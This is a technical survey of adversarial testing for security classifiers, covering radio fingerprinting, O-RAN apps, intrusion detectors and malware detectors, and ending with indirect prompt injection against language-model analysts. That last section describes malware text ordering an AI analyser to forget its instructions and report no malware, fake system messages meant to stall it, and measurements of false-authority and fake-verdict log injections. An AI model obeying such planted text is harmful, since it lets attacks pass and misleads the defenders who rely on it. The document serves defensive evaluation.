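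In the same study, the classifier failed even without an attacker. It reached 99.95% accuracy in training, but two hours later, at a different location, it misidentified one device as another 98.71% of the time. A tester should check a fingerprinting system on another day and in another place before attacking it. The system also needs an "unknown" label, because a classifier that can only output enrolled devices will identify every intruder as one of them.

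| Study | Devices | Distance | Power | Synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 20 transmitters, one receiver | 2 m for the recordings | PSR of −18 dB, added digitally | After two opening symbols, plus up to 1 ms |
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | 31 transmitters, one receiver, one attacker | Cable; 1.5 m clear; 1.5 m blocked; 7 m | Received SNR of 38, 26, 13.5–16 and 9–13 dB | Not needed |
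| *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study* | Four transmitters, one receiver, one attacker | Attacker 2 m from the receiver; links up to 18 m, none with a direct path | No added perturbation | Not needed |

*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) also combines real recordings with simulated attacks. It uses Wi-Fi signals recorded from transmitters placed a metre apart around a receiver, and simulates an eavesdropper beside the receiver. The perturbation changes only the fixed opening of each packet, so the message stays intact.

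*Practical implementation of modulation classification and adversarial attacks*, from the University of Houston, describes a software-defined-radio system that distinguishes four modulations. One-step attacks significantly reduced the accuracy of three networks. The longest attack path in the table above is seven metres, much shorter than the distances at which an armed force would monitor an opponent.

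### When the attacker can edit the measurements

An attacker who can change stored data, as in Open RAN (O-RAN) networks, doesn't have to transmit. In these networks, a controller runs small programs called xApps, which may come from different suppliers. One xApp might detect interference and another might steer traffic between cells. They read spectrograms or performance figures, such as throughput and signal quality, from a shared database. Base stations report the performance figures over a link called E2.

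A malicious xApp that can write to the database can change a measurement before another xApp reads it. If the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the stored measurement s, the classifier receives exactly s + δ, with no phase rotation or path loss. The attacker can read s first, so it doesn't have to predict the noise or synchronise with a signal. Direct-access simulation therefore models this attack accurately, although it overstates what a radio attacker can do.

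In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar and colleagues (2025) used data from an LTE and 5G testbed to test such an attack against two versions of an interference classifier, one that takes spectrograms as input and one that takes performance figures. The classifier has only two labels, interference or none, so a universal perturbation was enough for their purpose. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an earlier testbed experiment in which very small changes to an xApp's input drastically reduced its accuracy and, as a result, the network's capacity.

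The remaining obstacle is access control, because the attacker needs permission to write to the shared database. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) assumes that a malicious xApp can read and write the database. It cites a study by the O-RAN security working group, which noted that the databases lacked robust authentication and authorisation. The paper's attack needs no gradients. It replaces letters in stored network messages with lookalikes from other alphabets. A person wouldn't notice the change, but software treats the lookalikes as different characters.

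*A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) notes that IPsec encryption can secure E2 but adds delay and 57 bytes to each packet. The extra bytes make a 100-byte packet 57% larger but a 1,400-byte packet only about 4% larger. IPsec stops an outsider from altering reports on the link, but it doesn't stop an xApp that already has permission to change the database from doing so.

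*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (November 2026) listed false reports over E2 and false measurements from large numbers of compromised phones among the current threats. Access control alone won't stop the false measurements, because the phones are authorised to report. The operator has to check whether the reports are plausible, for example by comparing them with the base station's own measurements.

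To test the database, the operator can install a harmless xApp with ordinary permissions and try to change a measurement that another xApp uses. If the change succeeds, the operator should fix the permissions before spending money on a more robust classifier. If it fails, the operator should repeat the test after every software update and whenever it adds an xApp from a new supplier.

### A test ladder

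For attacks that do go over the air, the tester should add real-world conditions one at a time. If an attack works in simulation but fails outdoors, the cause may be timing, hardware, reflections or distance, and a tester who skipped the steps in between can't tell which.

| Step | What it adds | If the attack fools the classifier | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, first without a channel and then with one | Exact delivery, then chosen phase, delay and fading | The classifier has a weakness, but an opponent may not be able to reach it | Try a stronger search before concluding that the classifier is robust |
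| Equipment joined by cable | Real clocks, amplifiers and converters | The attack survives radio hardware | Give both radios the same clock; if the attack now works, synchronisation was the obstacle |
| Anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb reflections | Antennas and a direct path through the air | An opponent with a clear line of sight is a credible threat | Check power and antenna direction, then compare with the cable result |
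| Field trial | Reflections, movement, other transmitters and uncertain distance | The classifier is unfit for the tested use until someone fixes it or restricts its role | The attack failed at this site, with this power and knowledge |

At every step, the tester also runs the classifier without an attack and with noise of the same power as the attack, as in simulation. If accuracy is poor without an attack, the classifier isn't ready for this test. A fingerprinting test should also include complete forged signals, since these avoid the synchronisation problem.

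The cable step can also measure how precise an opponent would have to be. The tester shifts the perturbation's phase by known angles, delays it by known numbers of samples, and records the classifier's accuracy each time. If, for example, the attack works only within 40° and two samples, the buyer can ask whether the opponent in the written threat description could achieve that precision, given what it can observe. Cables and a shielded chamber keep the interference away from other users, whereas a field trial needs permission to transmit.

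In the field, the tester should begin with an attacker who knows the classifier's weights and the measured channel, then take away knowledge as Kim and colleagues did. If the best-informed attacker fails, the tester should increase the power of the attacker's transmitter or move it closer until the attack works or reaches the limits in the threat description. A result such as "fooled up to 200 metres by a one-watt transmitter" is useful because a commander can compare it with where an opponent might be.

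If 30 independent attempts at an attack all fail, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. Each attempt should use a new position or occasion, because hundreds of windows from one transmission share the same channel and may all succeed or fail together.

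## Testing a network intrusion detector with traffic that could exist

Unlike radio perturbations, which the channel can distort before they reach the classifier, network packets usually arrive much as the attacker sent them. But many intrusion detectors read only the connection records that software computes from the packets. Many published tests alter these records directly, without generating any traffic. Such tests are quick to run, but their results are hard to interpret because some of the altered records don't match any traffic that someone could send.

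### From packets to a connection record

A router or switch copies passing packets to the monitoring system. Flow software there groups packets with the same pair of addresses, pair of ports and protocol, then counts and times them and writes one record per connection. The record belongs to feature space, while the packets and the program that sent them belong to problem space. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) explains the difference using a connection's duration. A researcher working in feature space enters a larger number, but an attacker working in problem space has to make the malicious program pause between messages so that the record shows a longer duration.

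One change to the traffic usually alters several features. For example, padding a packet can raise both the largest packet length and the total length, as elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) note in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*. These side effects make it hard to work backwards from a desired record to packets that would produce it. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, this difficulty usually prevents an attacker from applying a gradient attack directly.

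An invented example shows how changing each field separately can produce a record of traffic that could not exist. A compromised machine tries a password on a server, and the flow software records six fields about what the machine sent. A researcher applies the fast gradient sign method, moving each field by 0.1 of its standard deviation in the direction that makes the record look more benign. The standard deviations are 50 packets, 8,000 bytes, 20 seconds, 200 bytes per packet, 40 packets per second and 0.5 flags. The last column shows the record if the attacker instead sends five more packets of 140 bytes each and stretches the connection to six seconds.

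| Field | Original | What determines it | After the gradient step | After a possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 20 | The attacker, above the minimum that a login needs | 25 | 25 |
| Bytes sent | 2,400 | The attacker, who can add bytes but rarely remove them | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| Duration | 4 s | The attacker, up to the server's time limit | 6 s | 6 s |
| Mean packet size | 120 bytes | Bytes divided by packets | 140 bytes | 124 bytes |
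| Packets per second | 5 | Packets divided by duration | 1 | 4.2 |
| SYN flags, which open a TCP connection | 1 | The protocol | 1.05 | 1 |

After the gradient step, the record has 1,600 bytes in 25 packets, an average of 64 bytes per packet, but its mean packet size is listed as 140. It has 25 packets in six seconds, or about four a second, but its packet rate is listed as one. It also has 1.05 SYN flags, which is impossible because flags are counted in whole numbers. The classifier still returns a label because it doesn't check whether the values are consistent.

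Suppose the classifier gives all six standardised fields equal weight. The gradient step moves its score by 0.6 towards "benign", while the possible change moves it by only about 0.15. But a real attacker doesn't have to stay within 0.1 standard deviations. Waiting another 20 seconds without sending anything more lengthens the connection to 24 seconds and lowers the rate to 0.8 packets per second, which moves the score by 1.1. The feature-space test therefore overstated the effect of a small change and missed a larger one that requires no skill.

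### Four conditions for a realistic test

The altered traffic must be valid, meaning that its packets follow the protocol and the totals, averages and rates in the record agree. The attack must also still work. *SoK* (2023), a systematic review of 98 publications on attacks and defences for intrusion detectors, shows that traffic can meet one condition without the other.

Its example is an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open, with gaps of 20 to 30 seconds between packets. The server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30 seconds. An altered version with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds still does harm. A version with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds is valid traffic, but the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives, so the attack fails. A record with a minimum gap of 26 seconds and a maximum of 24 describes traffic that cannot exist. A classifier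 might mislabel all three, and a test that counts only wrong labels would score them equally.

Testers often don't check that the attack still works. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* found this gap even in work that alters real packets. The check can be as simple as counting the password guesses that reach the server or measuring how slowly the web server answers other users.

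The attacker must also be able to make the change. Somebody who has taken over one office computer can choose what it sends and when, but can't edit the router's copy of the packets, the server's replies or the flow records. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research ignores this limit. Even on the compromised computer, some changes need administrator rights that the attacker may not have.

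Finally, the tester has to capture the altered traffic where the real monitor would and recompute the features from that capture. Editing a saved recording isn't enough, because larger packets take longer to send and the network may drop, delay or resend some of them. The monitor's capture may therefore differ from the edited file.

### Do the network's rules protect a detector?

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues tested and rejected the hypothesis that network detectors are harder to fool than image classifiers because so many alterations to traffic are impossible. The group included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory and published the final version of the paper in 2022.

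The researchers used two public datasets. NSL-KDD has 125,973 training records and 22,543 test records, in four attack classes and one benign class. UNSW-NB15 has 175,341 training records and 83,332 test records, in nine attack classes and one benign class. The researchers derived the rules from the training records. If a value never occurred there with a given protocol, the attack could not combine the two. TCP records could use 112 of the expanded NSL-KDD features, but UDP records could use only 27. The attacker knew the model's weights and changed as few features as possible, starting with the most influential.

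The attack succeeded on more than 95% of the records it tried, about the same rate as on two image datasets. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features per record on average. A universal perturbation of six features succeeded 100% of the time against all five neural networks trained on NSL-KDD. When the researchers held randomly chosen features fixed, the success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 original features, and it was still slightly under 50% with five.

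The detectors behind these alarming numbers were poor to begin with, with an accuracy of 77% on NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15. In the NSL-KDD run just mentioned, 2,532 of 6,416 attack records (39%) passed as benign before anyone altered them. Nobody would knowingly field such a detector, and its fragility is weak evidence about how easily a better one could be fooled.

The rules limited which values could occur with each protocol but didn't relate one number to another, so a TCP record with the contradictory packet size from the table above could satisfy them. They also didn't ensure that the altered attack would still work. One of the most common changes was to relabel the connection as internet chat, because chat connections in the dataset were nearly always benign, but a flood aimed at a web server can't reach it as chat traffic.

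Sheatsley and colleagues reasoned that holding randomly chosen features constant would stand in for preserving the features an attack needs. But the features an attacker controls aren't a random selection, and the researchers never rebuilt the traffic to see whether the attacks worked. They call rebuilding it by hand intractable and suggest that a commercial traffic generator could do it. Their results show that compatibility with the protocol alone gives a weak detector little protection, but they don't show how much the full set of constraints would help a good one.

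In *CPAD*, Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) set stricter rules. Their method separates the features an attacker can change from those it can't, alters the most influential changeable ones, and then projects the result onto the set of permitted records. The projection has the same role as in projected gradient descent. In the example above, it would replace the impossible mean of 140 bytes with one that matches the packet and byte counts. Koungni and colleagues report that the altered records evaded a deep-learning detector and kept the characteristics of the original attacks, which included password guessing, floods and traffic from hijacked computers.

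This is a better first test than an unconstrained attack, and it is meant for analysts who want to check their own detectors. But the test is only as good as its list of constraints. A record can obey every rule on the list and still match no possible traffic, because it breaks a rule that nobody wrote down.

### Changing the attack at its source

Verkerken and colleagues avoid the problem by changing what the attacker's computer does, letting it generate real traffic, and testing the detector on that traffic. They call this a host-space perturbation. Their literature search began with 316 papers, of which they analysed 201 by hand. None clearly tested a detector this way, and only 12 collected original data from a real network.

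Their main experiment used a password-guessing program with two modes. One makes up to six guesses over a single connection, and the other opens a new connection for each guess. An attacker can select the mode with a single character in the command and needs no extra privileges. The team trained five kinds of model on benign traffic and one mode of the attack. Every model detected at least 99% of held-out traffic from the mode it was trained on, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The table gives the detection rates for the other mode.

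| Training data | Decision tree | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS17, six-guess mode | 22% | 49% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| CICIDS17, all its attacks | 21% | 7% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| CICIDS18, six-guess mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Real network, six-guess mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Real network, one-guess mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

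CICIDS17 and CICIDS18 are public benchmarks, and the real network was a smart home with more than 35 active devices. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, boosted trees are trained in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and a support vector machine separates classes by the widest possible gap.

The boosted trees caught 99% of the new mode when they had learned only one attack, but almost none after training on every attack in the dataset, so more varied training data didn't necessarily help. An attacker with administrator rights can change the delay, loss and duplication of its own packets, but this generally didn't make it more successful. The team tried 24 combinations of these settings against the benchmark models, and detection stayed between 73% and 99%, except for one random forest, whose detection rate fell to zero. Changing the number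 of guesses the program makes in parallel had no effect on the records when the program attacked a single server.

#### A plausible imitation gives the wrong answer

The team also checked whether a researcher could have predicted these results without generating traffic. Six guesses per connection should mean about six times as many packets, so they took real records from one mode, multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six to imitate the other, and updated the features that depend on those counts. The altered records were consistent and obeyed the usual constraints. If they had been good imitations, models trained on real records from the imitated mode would have recognised them.

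The neural network and the support vector machine recognised the imitated traffic, but the decision tree, random forest and boosted trees recognised none of it. Real traffic from the two modes differed in ways that the factor of six didn't capture. Some timing features were more than 400% apart and others about 50%. A tester relying on the imitation would have reported that nonexistent traffic had evaded three models. This is strong evidence for recomputing features from captured traffic, even when the edited records look sensible.

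#### Evasion or a narrow education?

Verkerken and colleagues accept that these models may never have learned what password guessing looks like in general, only what one program looks like in one mode. They point out that an attacker doesn't care why the detector fails. That is true, but the reason affects the remedy. When they added examples of a missed variant to the training data, the models detected more than 99.9% of it, but detection improved only for the variants they had added.

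The experiment also covers only detectors that classify each connection separately. Trying 600 passwords takes about 100 connections at six guesses each and 600 at one guess each, so a simple count of connections to the login server would make the evasive one-guess mode easier to notice. A tester should run the altered attack against the whole monitoring system, including its ordinary rules and rate limits, before concluding that an intruder would escape detection.

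### Why a large feature-space test can mislead

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (June 2026), Raj, Bastian and colleagues tested which type of model best withstands attack. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1,231,411 connection records from internet-connected devices, covering benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack. They trained three models on 80% of the records, using 30 features, and tested them on the remaining 246,283. The attack budgets, which limit how much each feature can be changed, are measured in standard deviations of that feature.

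| Attack | Budget | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One-step | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| One-step | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| One-step | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

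The researchers conclude that high accuracy on ordinary traffic can hide severe weakness, and they recommend deploying convolutional networks. The warning about accuracy is sound, but the experiment does not fully support the recommendation.

The attacks changed each feature separately, without checking whether any traffic could produce the resulting values. In the invented example, a budget of 0.01 would add half a packet to the connection. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". They defend the method as a standard test of the model and, like elShehaby and Matrawy, reason that a model that passes a white-box test will also withstand weaker attackers. That holds only if the test includes everything the weaker attacker can do. Any attacker can wait 20 seconds, as in the example, but that is a change of one standard deviation,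 ten times the largest budget Raj and colleagues tried.

The forest's collapse may also have a cause that no attacker could exploit. Its features included an identifier for each connection and the time of the recording, which comes from the monitor's clock and can't be changed by an outsider. Dataset builders usually run each attack in a block, so a model can learn when an attack happened instead of what it looked like. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 would move a record by about 14 minutes, perhaps out of the block. The forest's accuracy under attack is also almost exactly the share of benign records in the test set, 26.9%, as it would be if the forest labelled nearly everything benign.

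Raj and colleagues blame the sharp thresholds in the forest's trees, which may well contribute. Retraining without the time and identifier would show how much. Until someone does that, a buyer shouldn't reject random forests because of this result, particularly since the perturbations were generated on the convolutional network and then transferred to the forest.

The winning models' names can also mislead. The "convolutional" network consists of six fully connected layers, and the recurrent one received all 30 features as a single step, so it had no sequence to process. In the password-guessing experiment, the ranking changed with the training data, and the boosted trees did best in one case while the neural network tied for first in another. The evidence so far doesn't support choosing a detector by its architecture.

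### An attacker who watches the detector work

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attack designed to work without access to the model's weights or outputs. The attacker makes small changes to traffic and measures the effects on the detector's computer, including its response time, dropped packets, and processor and memory use. The attacker then uses statistical tests to estimate which features matter most. In the experiment, these were duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second.

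Larger changes to those features reduced the accuracy of a random forest trained on the 2018 benchmark from 99.25% to 48%. The share of attacks it detected fell from 97% to 44%. An anomaly detector that the researchers added to look for the manipulation caught only 16% of the altered traffic.

The attack needs more access than "black-box" suggests. An outsider may notice delays if traffic has to pass through the detector, but normally can't read its processor load or memory use. Somebody who can has probably already broken into the monitoring system and may have simpler ways to silence it. The method also shifts each chosen feature by its own amount. Packets per second is total packets divided by duration, so separate shifts can produce the same contradictions as the gradient step in the table. The fall to 44% is therefore not an estimate of what an outsider could achieve. The study does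 show that a detector's workload can reveal which features matter, and a buyer can respond by restricting access to performance data.

### Induced false alarms

The same experiment also produced more false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged records that really were attacks, fell from 97% to 48%. If the altered test set had equal numbers of benign and malicious records, the detector wrongly flagged about 48% of the benign ones. The size of the increase is uncertain because the pre-attack figures fit a different mix, about one malicious record in eight. Either the mix changed or the percentages are averages over the classes.

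To raise false alarms this way, an attacker has to alter benign traffic, most of which belongs to other people. Sheatsley and colleagues similarly point out that flooding a detector with adversarial records would require direct access to its input. An ordinary attacker can only send harmless connections of its own that resemble an attack.

A realistic test of induced false alarms therefore changes one of the four conditions. The traffic still has to be valid and within the attacker's control, and the tester still has to recompute the features, but the connections have to be harmless and take few resources to send, instead of being effective as attacks. The tester sends several kinds of connection and records what share of each raises an alarm. In the earlier example of a network with 10 million connections a day, about 90,000 extra alarms were enough to bury the real ones. If 30% of the decoy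 connections trigger the detector, the attacker has to send 300,000 a day, or 3% of the normal traffic. If only 1% do, the attacker has to send nine million, and the operator would notice the extra traffic long before reading the alarms.

The test report should state the false alarm rate separately from the F1 score. Raj and colleagues found that, in their two neural networks, F1 fell most for benign traffic, from nearly 1 to about 0.2 under the strongest one-step attack. But that score falls both when the detector flags harmless connections and when it passes attacks as harmless, and an operator needs to know which error occurred.

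### Old data and unfamiliar networks

All these results depend on the traffic recordings used. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a dataset from a 1999 competition, and Sheatsley and colleagues note that even a similar network would behave differently today because of newer hardware and software. Researchers later found errors in the 2017 and 2018 benchmarks and published corrected versions, which Verkerken and colleagues used. A tester should ask which version a supplier used before comparing the supplier's figures with anyone else's.

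Flaws like these can make a detector look weaker than it is. The link between chat and benign traffic in NSL-KDD gave the attack an easy method that might not work on a real network. A model that has learned recording times may perform far worse when a test changes them, even though no attacker could change them.

The same flaws can also make a detector look robust. Suppose every attack in a dataset came from one computer, and the model learned its address. The detector will flag every altered version of the attack because the address never changes, but it will miss an intruder who uses another computer. Before testing, the buyer should remove addresses, identifiers and absolute times from the features, retrain the model and check whether it still works.

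Splitting one recording at random into training and test sets hides the problem. A single run of an attack program can produce thousands of nearly identical records, so the test set contains close copies of the training records. The password-guessing models scored at least 99% on such a test, but most then missed the other mode completely. Rare classes are also hard to test. The 246,283 test records in the June 2026 comparison included only one case of ARP spoofing, in which a machine impersonates another on the local network, so the detection rate for that class could only be 0% or 100%, and neither figure would be meaningful.

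Moving a detector to another network can lower its detection rate even if nobody alters the attack. The 24 combinations of delay, loss and duplication show this on a small scale, since the attack program and its settings stayed the same. Results on transfer between models don't measure this effect. Sheatsley and colleagues report that adversarial examples transferred to other neural networks 73% of the time on average, but those networks had learned from different parts of the same dataset.

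Running the unaltered attack on both the training network and the buyer's network lets a tester separate the effect of changing networks from the effect of altering the attack. Suppose a detector catches 99% of an attack on the network where it was trained, 80% of the same attack on the buyer's network, and 75% of an altered version there. Without the 80% figure, the tester would attribute a loss of 24 percentage points to the alteration, which caused only five.

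If the detector catches only 20% of the unaltered attack on the buyer's network and 18% of the altered one, a tester might report the two-point drop as robustness, even though the detector was already missing most of the attack. A detector that flags nearly everything on an unfamiliar network will also keep a high detection rate under any attack, so the tester has to run the buyer's benign traffic through it too and count the false alarms.

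## Testing malware detectors, traffic classifiers and language-model analysts

A malware author writes the whole file, while a network intruder controls only one side of a connection. The malware author can also buy a copy of the security product and test files against it in private, and needs only one version to get through. If each new version had an independent 2% chance of passing, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 200 versions passed. Real versions resemble each other, so the odds improve more slowly, but the author can see which version worked by testing it on the private copy.

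Malware detection has the clearest record of people, mostly researchers, evading deployed security products. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations against products from Cylance, Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks, and note that none led to attacks in the wild. These demonstrations prove that evasion is feasible, but provide little evidence of how often criminals or states use such methods.

### Changing a program without breaking it

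An altered program is useful to an attacker only if it still works. *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification in Cybersecurity* (McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues, 2022) treats this requirement as the main difference from attacks on images. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) expresses the requirement as formal conditions. If z is the original program, T is the attacker's sequence of changes, and φ is the software that computes a program's features, then the attacker wants the detector to label φ(T(z)) benign, subject to four conditions.

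| Condition | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T belongs to a stated set of changes | The attacker is able to make every change |
| Preserved semantics | z and T(z) behave alike on every test in a stated set | The malware still does its job |
| Plausibility | T(z) passes a stated set of checks, usually by a person | An analyst would take it for a real program |
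| Robustness to preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A | The change survives, for example, a tool that strips out unused code |

The second condition relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Testers therefore have to say which functions they checked. The last two conditions go beyond those for realistic network traffic.

Changes to a program also bring along features the attacker didn't want. If x is the original list of features and δ the change the attacker aimed for, the result is

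φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. Suppose a detector flags any file that scores above zero, and a malicious file scores 2.2. Adding a benign component lowers the score by 0.8, so three components should be enough. But each one also needs supporting code that raises the score by 0.3. The net gain is 0.5 per component, and the attacker needs five.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same constraints. The converse holds only if the attacker can also produce every permitted change in a real program. A tester who proves that no permitted feature change fools the detector has therefore also ruled out real attacks, provided the list of permitted changes is complete. A tester who finds a feature-space attack still needs a working program to show that the attack is real.

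Pierazzi and colleagues then built working programs from a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malicious. They attacked DREBIN, a detector that adds up weights for the components an app contains, and a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors and added code from benign apps but kept it from running. Before the attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps. The hardened version caught 4,108, so hardening had lowered the detection rate from 90% to 69%. Both detectors classified every altered app that the researchers managed to build as benign.

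That perfect score leaves out the apps on which the code-editing software crashed. The researchers confirmed only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on the design of the changes to keep the malicious functions intact. Both detectors read the file without running it, so a product that watches what an app does might still have caught them. Even so, the result is a reason not to measure robustness by the number of features an attacker must change. Most of the edits took less than 100 seconds per app, and the apps that evaded the hardened detector looked nearly as ordinary as the rest.

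A malware detector can also fail without any attacker. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested detectors on 184,103 Windows programs. One that reads raw bytes caught 99.92% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Canale then kept all the benign programs built with one set of development tools out of the training data and included them in the test. The same kind of detector now caught no malware at any threshold that kept false alarms to 1% or less, because it had partly learned to recognise the tools. A detector that used features of the file's structure still caught 99.2%. A buyer should ask for this test before paying for an adversarial one, because splitting the files randomly into training and test sets won't reveal the problem.

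### Three products that failed

In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported getting malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network, by adding harmless content from a video game to the files. According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, the product missed almost 90% of 384 altered files, including the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. The score of one password-stealing tool rose from −852 to +999 on a scale from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). The model was biased in favour of the game, apparently because Cylance had tried to avoid false alarms on it.

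Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and announced three changes. It added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carry too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time according to its discoverers and 50% according to the vendor. The difference hardly matters to a buyer, because an attacker who fails with one file can try another.

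The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. In September, Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reported that the home edition was still exposed. A buyer should therefore ask which editions a fix covers, and repeat the test with benign content that the vendor has not seen.

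The 2025 paper *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes a weakness in Google's Gmail that testing the malware detectors alone would have missed. Gmail uses one model to identify each file's type and send the file to a detector for that type. Changing 13 bytes of a malware file fooled this model in 90% of cases, so the file went to an unsuitable detector. Google has since deployed a strengthened model, which even a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes fools only 20% of the time.

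The third failure was a side result of *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which added text to malicious files to mislead language models. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original files but missed ten of those 39 after the text was added. Defender doesn't interpret the text, so Choi and colleagues think the addition disturbed the file features that its rules match. A tester who repeats the measurement should also add meaningless data of the same size to see whether that causes misses too.

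### Encrypted traffic

A classifier can use the size, direction and timing of a connection's packets even when software can't read their contents. Defenders use such classifiers to find command traffic, the messages between an intruder and a compromised machine. They need this method for malware such as the Mac program described in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), which receives its commands, encrypted twice, through the messaging service Telegram and drops the connection if an ordinary inspection proxy tries to decrypt it.

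Eavesdroppers use the same kind of classifier to work out which websites people visit. To counter this, privacy tools pad messages to hide their size, and delay packets or add dummy ones to hide their timing. An intruder can use the same methods to disguise malicious traffic from a classifier.

*Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam, Imani and colleagues, 2018) measured how much bandwidth and delay such padding adds on Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which site. Without padding, a neural network identified the site, out of 95, with 98% accuracy. The arrangement of the padding evidently matters more than the amount. A defence that added dummy packets used 64% more bandwidth, yet accuracy stayed above 90%. Another defence, which made pairs of sites look alike, cut accuracy to just under 50%, about what guessing between the two sites would give, with 31% more bandwidth and 34% more delay.

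Those overheads are a burden for somebody loading web pages but hardly restrain command traffic. An implant that sends 300 bytes a minute uses 0.43 megabytes a day, and even ten times as much would go unnoticed in an office's traffic. At the same overhead rates, an intruder copying 100 gigabytes of files would have to send another 31 to 64 gigabytes. A tester should therefore measure command traffic and bulk theft separately, and allow the attacker generous padding for command traffic.

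A detector that treats padding as suspicious would flag legitimate privacy tools, as well as traffic that a military network pads to hide how busy it is. Such padding also makes detection harder on that network. The test set therefore needs padded benign traffic as well as padded attacks.

### When the evidence contains instructions

Security teams increasingly give alerts, logs and suspicious code to a language model, which returns a label, a summary or a recommendation. The model receives its operator's instructions and the material to be analysed as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and nothing in that format reliably separates the two. An attacker who can write part of a log entry or a file can therefore insert text that the model may treat as an instruction, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

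In the attacks described so far, the attacker's problem was to

maximise J(x + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

With a language model, let s be the operator's instructions, e the genuine evidence and a the attacker's text. The attacker's problem becomes

maximise P("benign" | s, e, a) over every text a that fits the field

The second problem has no limit ε on the size of the change. The text can be long and obvious, and the evidence e can stay as it was. The straight-line approximation also fails, because half a sentence doesn't have half the effect. A certified radius for small numerical changes therefore offers no protection. A tester can't try every text either, because a field of 50 tokens, with 100,000 possibilities for each, allows 10²⁵⁰ of them. The attacker doesn't need a gradient and can write something persuasive instead.

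#### What malware authors have tried

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reported the first public example in June 2025, an anonymously uploaded Windows program containing text that told an AI analyser to forget its instructions and report finding no malware. The text failed against both OpenAI models the researchers tried, o3 and GPT-4.1. The program looked unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

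A year later, SentinelLABS found a more elaborate attempt in the Mac malware, which it attributes with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and failed operations. They seem intended to make an AI analyser give up, not to make it call the file harmless. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works. A buyer can still check what the system does when the model refuses, stops early or returns nothing. If the file then leaves the queue, the attacker has succeeded even though the model never called the file harmless.

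#### Commands fail more often than stories

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured which kinds of text in a log mislead a language-model analyst. The analyst was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and each condition included 120 malicious log entries. Plain orders to ignore the instructions never produced a benign label. False claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from an administrator, worked 68% of the time. Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict spoiled 96% of the summaries.

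| Protection | False authority: attack labelled benign | Fake verdict: misleading summary | Average over all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

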